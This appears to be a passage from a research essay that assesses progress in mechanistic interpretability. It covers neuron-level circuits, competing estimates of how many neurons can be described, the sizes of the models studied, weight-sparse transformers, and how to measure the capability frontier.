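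Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all other neurons to their average activations. If the model still preferred the right verb as strongly as before, the circuit was fully faithful. They then set the circuit's neurons to their averages and left the others unchanged, to check that the preference disappeared. With about 200 neurons, the circuits came close to a perfect result on both tests. They call the result of the second test "completeness", but it is unrelated to Anthropic's score of that name, and its ideal value is 0 instead of 1.

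Earlier comparisons had used an MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect with a better method, which needs one backward pass through the model instead of the usual ten. With both changes, neurons did as well as the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

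This seems to conflict with the finding by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic that transcoders gave much better graphs than neurons. But they tested neurons only after zeroing every activation below a threshold, which Arora and colleagues argue made the comparison unfair. The tasks also differed. Choosing between two verb forms is a far narrower task than predicting the next word of arbitrary text, which might need a much larger neuron circuit.

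They then repeated the Dallas experiment as part of a set of 50 questions about state capitals. The automatic procedure found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

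Two methods found the same steps in two different models, which is encouraging. The result also removes one obstacle to measuring coverage, because nobody has to train an expensive dictionary for each new model. But the 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the circuit, and someone chose them because they made sense. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, though they have since built an automated system to group and describe them.

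### Long reasoning and agents

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, but an attribution graph covers only one token. At one to two hours per graph, a person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or up to a year of full-time work, to go through 1,000 tokens. Most research on long reasoning therefore explains units other than single tokens.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar treat whole sentences as the steps of the computation. They point out the further difficulty that a reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning each time. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduces a faster way to trace a long answer back to the parts of the prompt that mattered. Older tools were very slow on such answers and tended to credit the model's own intermediate reasoning instead of the prompt. Both approaches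 can identify what an answer depended on, but not the features or neurons that produced it.

Graphs can also be useful without anyone reading them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether a piece of reasoning is correct, using statistics of its graphs such as the number of active features, the influence of the error nodes and the shortest path from the prompt to the output. This could help detect mistakes, but a correct prediction doesn't increase the number of behaviours that anyone can explain.

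Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, keep the features but shrink the graph. They average the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and train an autoencoder on the averages, so each turn has 128 active features regardless of its length. For ten turns of 300 tokens each, an ordinary autoencoder with 128 active features per token would produce 384,000 feature activations at each layer, while theirs produces 1,280.

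The averaged features describe a turn's general character well. When a model wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the averaged features included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the ordinary features showed only that the text was about numbers. But averaging discards detail about individual tokens. The autoencoder had an error of about 10 percent on the averages and 180 percent on single tokens, which is worse than always predicting zero. A graph made from these features may show that an earlier request influenced a later answer without showing the steps in between.

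Work on agents is even narrower. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces circuits for memory tasks in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the smallest one, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Anthropic's 18-layer model. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since the memory study used 50 prompts for each stage of its task, while Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out easy tokens. Nobody seems to have published a coverage figure for a frontier model on a complete agent task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program.

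## Counting the neurons that can be described

Anthropic's estimate of graph coverage is a single number, but there are several estimates of the share of neurons that researchers can describe. These rose from about 2 percent in 2023 to about 90 percent in 2026, but the researchers in 2026 studied different models, used better tools, counted a different unit and applied a different rule for what counts as understood. A straight line through the two points reaches 100 percent in early 2027, but no one can justify extending the line without first working out how much of the rise came from each change.

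### The low scores of 2023

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". A rater scored neurons in their one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

In the same year, a project at OpenAI tried to automate the work. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used the explanation alone to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The explanation's score depended on how closely the predictions followed the real values. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, reports that it found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

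Even these two results don't belong on the same graph. A median of 0 means that at least half of the neurons scored 0, but it doesn't show how many scored well. The 1.7 percent is the share of neurons that passed a prediction test, which is harder than convincing a human rater. An explanation such as "words about ships" could be right about the topic and still predict the neuron's activation strengths badly.

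### What the 90 percent counts

The high figure comes from Cammarata's October 2026 essay. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

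The idea of a pole comes from how neurons work in current models. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can be large and positive but never falls much below zero. Qwen's neurons multiply two numbers together. If $x$ is the token's residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights belonging to the neuron, its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

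The first factor works as a gate. It is close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is well below zero, and roughly equal to $g \cdot x$ when that is well above zero. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the stream. These invented inputs show the main cases:

| $g \cdot x$ | $u \cdot x$ | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Strong push along $w$ |
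| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Strong push in the opposite direction |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost none |

A neuron's positive activations are one pole and its negative activations are the other. The two poles can respond to different text and have opposite effects, so it makes sense to describe each separately. But counting poles can give a different percentage from counting neurons. If 90 percent of poles have one main job, then between 80 and 90 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole. The figure is 80 percent if the remaining poles all belong to different neurons, and 90 percent if they come in pairs. Many of the neurons counted this way could still have a different job at each pole.

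Deciding what counts as one job also takes judgement. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with an offshoot, though someone who looked only at the neuron after training might count two unrelated jobs. Cammarata thinks most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity arose in this way.

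The count also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations a rater reads. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose such a neuron activates on 1,000 tokens. Of the 100 strongest activations, 95 are on text about the Titanic. Of the other 900, 300 are on text about the Titanic, 450 about other voyages and 150 about steam engines. A rater who reads only the top 100 will find that one topic covers 95 percent of them, while a rater who reads all 1,000 will find that the Titanic accounts for under 40 percent and may count three topics.

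Cammarata warns that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what the rater counts as one thing, and included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. In small samples examined more closely, looking at strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. That criterion is looser than having one main job, so the rise from 90 to 97 percent isn't an improvement either.

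Other researchers still count differently. Liu, Miao and colleagues called polysemanticity widespread in *NeuronScope* (January 2026). The neurons of language models can't have changed much between January and October. The Titanic neuron is polysemantic under a rule that counts every distinct concept in the text that activates it, but not under Cammarata's rule.

### Testing the descriptions

A rater who looks for a common thread afterwards will often find one, so a better test is whether a description predicts something new. Cammarata and others at Goodfire ran such tests in a companion study in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them, then gave the descriptions to a judge model.

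In the first test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions are about the right subject, but random text is an easy alternative. The description "shipwrecks" would separate passages about the Titanic from random text almost as well as "the Titanic" would. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms when firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right about 95 percent of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, along with 4,995 where it doesn't.

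In the second test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its activations token by token. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the simulation repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were repairable, a score of 73 percent would mean that the simulation repaired about 58.

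The judge could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing of the three results, since a description that only summarised the examples its author had seen would probably fail this test. It doesn't show that the description is complete, because a description that left out a second function of the neuron could still pass.

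All three tests favour strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions become more precise as activations get stronger. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Whether the weak activations matter

Focusing on strong activations may miss what the weak ones carry, a concern that arose earlier with SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit), a nonlinear function Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. SoLU did so but reduced performance, which an extra normalisation step recovered. According to the discussion post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the designers came to suspect that this step reintroduced superposition through the smaller activations, so the large activations could look easy to interpret even if the small ones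 carried information that didn't fit.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested this by removing weak activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on every token raised the loss by 2.9 percent. The weak activations therefore contribute little to the average prediction, but a 2.9 percent rise in loss is equivalent to losing about 44 percent of the training compute if loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor.

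The 92.2 percent also leaves out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which works on every token and which Goodfire left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that counting them raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. When all of the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12 percent of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

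The same analysis covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the loss within that limit. The results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, were:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
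| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In each family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. A forecaster could therefore conclude that larger models are easier to understand by extrapolating the share, or harder by extrapolating the number. The number seems more relevant to someone who has to explain a particular prediction. At one description a minute, reading about every neuron needed for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take almost 4,800 hours.

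The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only French text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will appear to specialise in French. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models seems to come from the sorting. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and nobody has yet run the check there. These results concern how many neurons a model needs, so they don't directly test whether 90 percent of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai's study of that claim is still to come.

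### What a neuron adds

Most counts of interpretable neurons are based on the text that makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, instead studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream. This contribution is always some multiple of the neuron's fixed vector.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the same name, "John", both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. But a list of the passages that activate it would suggest two unrelated functions, and an existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

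Using this approach, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is stronger than Cammarata's in one way, because it is based on what the neuron does to the model's output. But it is a share of cases rather than neurons, and it only counts concepts that appear together, so it doesn't show that 99 percent of neurons have one job. A neuron whose positive pole concerned cats and whose negative pole concerned taxes would never be counted, because it can't be positive and negative on the same token.

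They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Researchers therefore wouldn't need a new vocabulary for every layer, which would save a great deal of work. Facts were more spread out, so making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

Descriptions of neurons already have practical uses that don't require describing 90 percent of the neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that respond to harmful text. These generally detected it better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training. Shone and Dunlap also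 tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of these appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### How much of the rise is progress

Part of the rise comes from changes in the models themselves. Cammarata's best evidence for this comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Researchers who first studied its last layer found almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. The designers made those improvements to help deep layers learn better, and accidentally made the network easier to interpret. If something similar happened in language models, that is good news, but interpretability researchers didn't cause it and can't count on it continuing. A future architecture could accidentally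 make neurons harder to interpret.

Better tools are a more reliable kind of progress. One of Cammarata's tools made the Titanic neuron appear to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the text before each token. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Fixing the tool removed a false case of polysemanticity without loosening any rule. In 2023, a model wrote each explanation from a set of passages, whereas Goodfire's agents can run experiments on the neuron and revise their hypotheses.

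Counting poles instead of neurons raises the percentage without anyone learning more, although it makes sense for neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. The change in what counts as one job is harder to judge. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by the computation they take part in, and treat similarity between the passages as secondary. This is reasonable, because passages that look unrelated may share a pattern that becomes visible only once someone knows the computation. MIT Technology Review's example, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), is an Inception neuron that responded to both cars and cats, apparently because both contain a V shape. If that is right, describing the neuron as a V detector is a discovery, and the old count was wrong. But the new rule is also easier to satisfy, so a higher score under it isn't comparable with the old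 one.

Someone could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scoring by rating the old model under the new rules and the new model under the old ones. The two figures in the corners of this table are rounded versions of the published ones, and the other two are invented:

| | 2023 tools and rules | 2026 tools and rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2% | 60% (invented) |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% (invented) | 90% |

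With these numbers, the new tools and rules account for 58 points of the 88-point rise if researchers change them before the model, and 80 if they change them after it. The newer model accounts for the remaining 30 or 8 points. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the rules would take further tests. Nobody seems to have published the missing figures, so the rise from 2 to 90 percent doesn't give a rate of progress.

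The measure also has little room left to rise. In a model about the size of the largest Gemma 3, with 1.3 million neurons, 2 to 4 percent of the poles would be roughly 50,000 to 100,000. Describing all of them would raise the measure by only a few percentage points, even if the most dangerous behaviour depended on them.

### How 90 percent and 0.01 percent can both be sincere

Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. He was responding to Cammarata's essay, which he said gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Media Monitor* also reports doubts from Neel Nanda and Chris Potts of Stanford University. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, though he wrote in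 *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that dismissing the field outright seems "ill-considered". Goodfire's November study partly answers his complaint about a hunch, because it reports tests that the descriptions could have failed.

Counting neurons does less to answer the complaint about the underlying problems. As Lindsey describes it, Anthropic's old goal of full understanding was to decompose a model into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. Even a perfect list of neurons would complete only the first part, and only for the MLPs, because the count leaves out attention heads. The two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied had no MLPs and so no neurons to describe, but researchers still had to discover how their attention heads completed "Dursley".

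Twenty neurons that are each either on or off can form about a million patterns. Knowing what each neuron detects doesn't show which of those patterns later layers respond to, or what they do in response. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the related point that a feature in superposition can be spread over many neurons. Even if most neurons have one main job, combinations of neurons could therefore store further features. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question. Arora and colleagues showed that small circuits of neurons can account for some narrow tasks, but that is far from explaining how all the neurons work together.

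The unit of Hilton's estimate is unclear, but the two figures could both be right. Suppose a model has a million neurons, which form about 500 billion pairs, and one pair in 1,000 interacts in a way that matters. Researchers would then have 500 million interactions to explain. If they could describe 900,000 neurons but had explained only 50,000 interactions, they would have described 90 percent of the neurons and explained 0.01 percent of the interactions. They could describe the remaining 100,000 neurons without explaining any more interactions.

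Hilton's organisation, ARC, also holds explanations to the much stricter standard of surprise accounting, which covers a network's individual weights. A one-sentence description of a neuron leaves out nearly all of the thousands of weights that determine exactly when it fires. That omission may not matter for listing a model's concepts, but it could be most of the difficulty in estimating the probability of a very rare catastrophe.

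A neuron's description can pass every test on ordinary text and still omit a mode that matters in a situation nobody has tried. Goodfire gives the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. In a corpus with few storm reports, that neuron would appear to respond only to Colorado. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls that the field began partly to anticipate how models would behave in unexpected situations.

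One way to bring the two figures closer together is to simulate every neuron from its description at once and measure the model's loss. Goodfire's 73 percent comes from repairing the damage done by removing one neuron, and errors could build up when all of a model's neurons depend on one another's simulations. The 2025 attempt to do this with a transcoder's latents replaced only one layer and recovered roughly none of the loss. If neuron descriptions did much better across a whole model, that would be evidence of progress, on the same scale as the loss measurements for other methods.

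## Charting the size of the models studied

The size of the models that researchers study has grown the fastest of the four metrics. Bricken and colleagues worked on a one-layer transformer in 2023. By February 2026, Goodfire had trained a sparse autoencoder on a model with a trillion parameters. This growth may overstate progress, because an autoencoder on one layer of a huge model may explain very little of it.

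### The largest models that researchers have applied tools to

Among the models studied, most of the large ones with published sizes come from Goodfire's work, because it uses models whose weights anyone can download. Goodfire released autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two for DeepSeek R1 and describes them as the first public ones for a model of that scale. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, also from Goodfire, covers Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study their own models and keep the sizes secret.

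| Date | Model | Parameters | Tool | Layers covered | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | One-layer transformer | Tiny (512 neurons) | Autoencoders, up to 131,072 latents | The only one | No single measure |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Undisclosed | Autoencoder, 34 million latents | 1 | Up to 35% of variance |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Autoencoder, 16 million latents | 1 | Performs like a model with 10% of the compute |
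| January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | Autoencoder | 1 | None found |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | MLPs in every layer | 21.7% reconstruction error |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Two autoencoders | At most 2 | None found |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 1 trillion | Autoencoder | 1 | Not reported |
| October 2026 | Models in Cammarata's essay | Up to trillions | Audits of neurons | Samples of neurons | No separate figure for the largest |

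The number of layers covered has hardly changed. Researchers tend to cover more of a model when it is small. Neuronpedia offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B from the OpenMOSS group, whose replacement models cover attention as well as the MLPs. It also lists a May 2026 autoencoder for the mid-sized Qwen3-32B that covers only one layer and has about 65,000 latents.

The known sizes grew 14-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. Researchers can only study models they can access, so for growth to continue at that rate, a model with a quadrillion parameters would have to be available to them by early 2029. Moonshot has since announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 93 layers in the part that handles text and dates the release of the weights to 27 July 2026. Nobody seems to have published an autoencoder for K3, though Cammarata's audits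 may have included models of that size. If someone published one, the largest autoencoder entry would rise 2.8-fold, mostly because Moonshot had built a bigger model.

### What a trillion parameters takes

To train an autoencoder, researchers need the model's activations on a large amount of text. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but that Kimi K2 Thinking needed billions because larger models encode more concepts and finer distinctions. Goodfire collected activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens. These took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

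The main difficulty was speed, because the job would have taken about a year at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and splits long texts into chunks, so the activations come out in an order that doesn't match the original texts. The model is also too large for one GPU, so SGLang divides each layer's work among eight GPUs, and each has only part of the result until they combine their work.

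Goodfire copied the activations just after the GPUs had combined their results. A separate process then moved the activations to disk without delaying the model and grouped them by source text. Goodfire also used texts written in advance, which a model can process many tokens at a time, whereas it generates new text one token at a time.

Ten groups of eight GPUs, each group processing 14,000 tokens per second, finished in six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The run used about 480 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,400 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Goodfire does not report the cost, the dictionary's size, or the reconstruction error. It does report that turning the autoencoder's features up or down changed the model's written reasoning, which is evidence that some features affect what the model does.

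Training the dictionary can cost far more than collecting the activations. An autoencoder with $n$ latents, for activations with $d$ entries, has about $2nd$ parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so with $T$ tokens,

$$\text{operations} \approx 12\,n\,d\,T.$$

The following figures are illustrative and assume activations with 7,000 entries, GPUs that perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, and the same price of $3 per hour.

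| Dictionaries | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents at one layer | 3 billion | 175 | $500 |
| 1 million latents at each of 93 layers | 3 billion | 16,000 | $49,000 |
| 100 million latents at each of 93 layers | 60 billion | 33 million | $98 million |

Even the training in the last row may not be enough, because Zaher and colleagues estimated that a dictionary of just one million latents needed sixty billion tokens, and that was for a much smaller model. Better software could lower all of these costs, but the range would still be enormous, and every row would add the same entry to a chart of model sizes. The chart therefore mainly tracks which models are available, how good the engineering is and how much someone is willing to spend.

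### Training models to be readable

All of this work starts from a finished model that nobody designed to be understood. In November 2025 a team at OpenAI tried changing the training instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero. (Leo Gao also led the work on the GPT-4 autoencoder.)

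Each neuron in these models connects to only a few entries of the residual stream, rather than to all of them as in an ordinary transformer, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons and entries. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At most points in the network, they also kept only about a quarter of the activations.

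The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an automatic procedure removed as many units as it could, by freezing them at their average activations, while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right answer. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit's units, the model did badly on the task.

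A small circuit could still be impossible to understand, so Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and worked through the circuit for each by hand, spending about a day on each one. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

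Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list of numbers with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model would correctly close two. The same two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, so the model would wrongly close only one.

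The real model did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too. Predicting particular mistakes is a much harder test than matching a loss, and reconstruction by hand would require this kind of evidence. It's also one of the better signs that lessons from sparse models might apply to ordinary ones.

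Each of these explanations covers the model's behaviour on one task, but the model's parts do much more than that. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was only partly interpretable. Gao and colleagues also say their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than freezing units at their averages.

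Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable ability. They therefore perform like ordinary models given 0.1 to 1 percent of the compute, while GPT-4 with its autoencoder inserted performs like a model given 10 percent of GPT-4's. The comparison is rough, since the sparse model is a complete working model and the autoencoder replaced only one layer. Part of the problem is hardware. An H100 GPU performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units, which suit scattered nonzero weights.

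Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability. But Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They would like to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. If sparse models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as many operations as ordinary models of the same ability, matching GPT-3 would take between $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $3 \times 10^{26}$. They also warn that stronger models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description could capture.

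Researchers might also use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into an ordinary four-layer model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark instead of a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, but suggest that bridges could help researchers study a narrow, important subject such as deception without having to explain the whole model.

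In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They start from the problem that a part of a model can do one thing on the text used to study it and something else on other text. Gao and colleagues had found that some nodes kept a single meaning across all of the training text and others did not. A conference abstract of the follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes an automated system, built on a language model, for examining weights over the full training distribution. Examining weights this way is closer to explaining a whole model than tracing 20 tasks is, but the models studied are still far weaker than any commercial one.

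### The largest models anyone has nearly explained

A chart of the models that someone has come close to explaining looks completely different from the first one.

| Date | Model | Size | What the account covers | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Transformer without MLPs | 2 layers | Two induction heads | 86% of the gap in loss |
| 2024 | Transformers that find the largest of four numbers | 8,300 parameters | The whole model | Proves 95.3% accuracy, against 99.92% in reality |
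| November 2025 | Weight-sparse transformers | At most tens of millions of nonzero weights | Three simple tasks | Two circuits explained, one partly |
| January 2026 | AlgZoo network | 32 parameters | The whole model | "More-or-less" fully understood |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion parameters | Choice between two verb forms | About 200 neurons nearly suffice, but few have a described role |

The table leaves out the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, because when only the components that seem necessary are kept, the model performs like one trained with less than half as much compute.

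The models explained in full shrank from 8,300 parameters to 32 because ARC applies a stricter standard, which the earlier explanations might not meet. Explanations of single tasks cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, but only if finding the relevant neurons counts as explaining the task. A forecaster can therefore get a rising trend, a falling one or none at all from this table, depending on the standard.

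If applying tools to larger models reliably led to understanding them, the size of the largest fully explained model should also have grown, perhaps after a delay. There is no sign of this yet. A handful of studies over a few years can't rule out a long delay, but they give no basis for estimating its length.

### Choosing a scale for the frontier

To say how far research is behind the frontier, a forecaster also needs a scale that covers both the models researchers have studied and the most capable ones. Parameter counts help in estimating what a tool will cost, but they are hard to use as this scale because the companies with the strongest models don't publish them and outside estimates are unreliable. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov lowered a guess for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to about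 450 billion after a single new disclosure about training compute.

In a December 2026 post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan argued that better algorithms were the main source of recent growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. He also thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in one training run. Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan and McCandlish said only "most".

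If Kaplan is right, size and training compute are weak measures of how much there is to understand in a model, because two models that match on both can differ greatly in what they have learned. Someone who explained a 2024 model would then be further from explaining a 2026 model than the difference in size or compute suggests.

Pretraining loss is the loss after a model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It includes the effect of better algorithms, but it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The report by 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that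 combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

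This is a problem for interpretability metrics too, since a replacement could match the original model's loss on ordinary text while lacking the problem-solving ability that separates o1 from GPT-4o.

A capability index seems the best measure of the frontier, because it reflects what a model can do regardless of how its developers achieved it. On Anthropic's index, a complete explanation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, would cover a model 39 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The gap is 46 points to the strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November 2026, which outside researchers can't study. A more capable model doesn't necessarily have proportionally more to explain, though, since a model could improve by making better use of mechanisms it already had.

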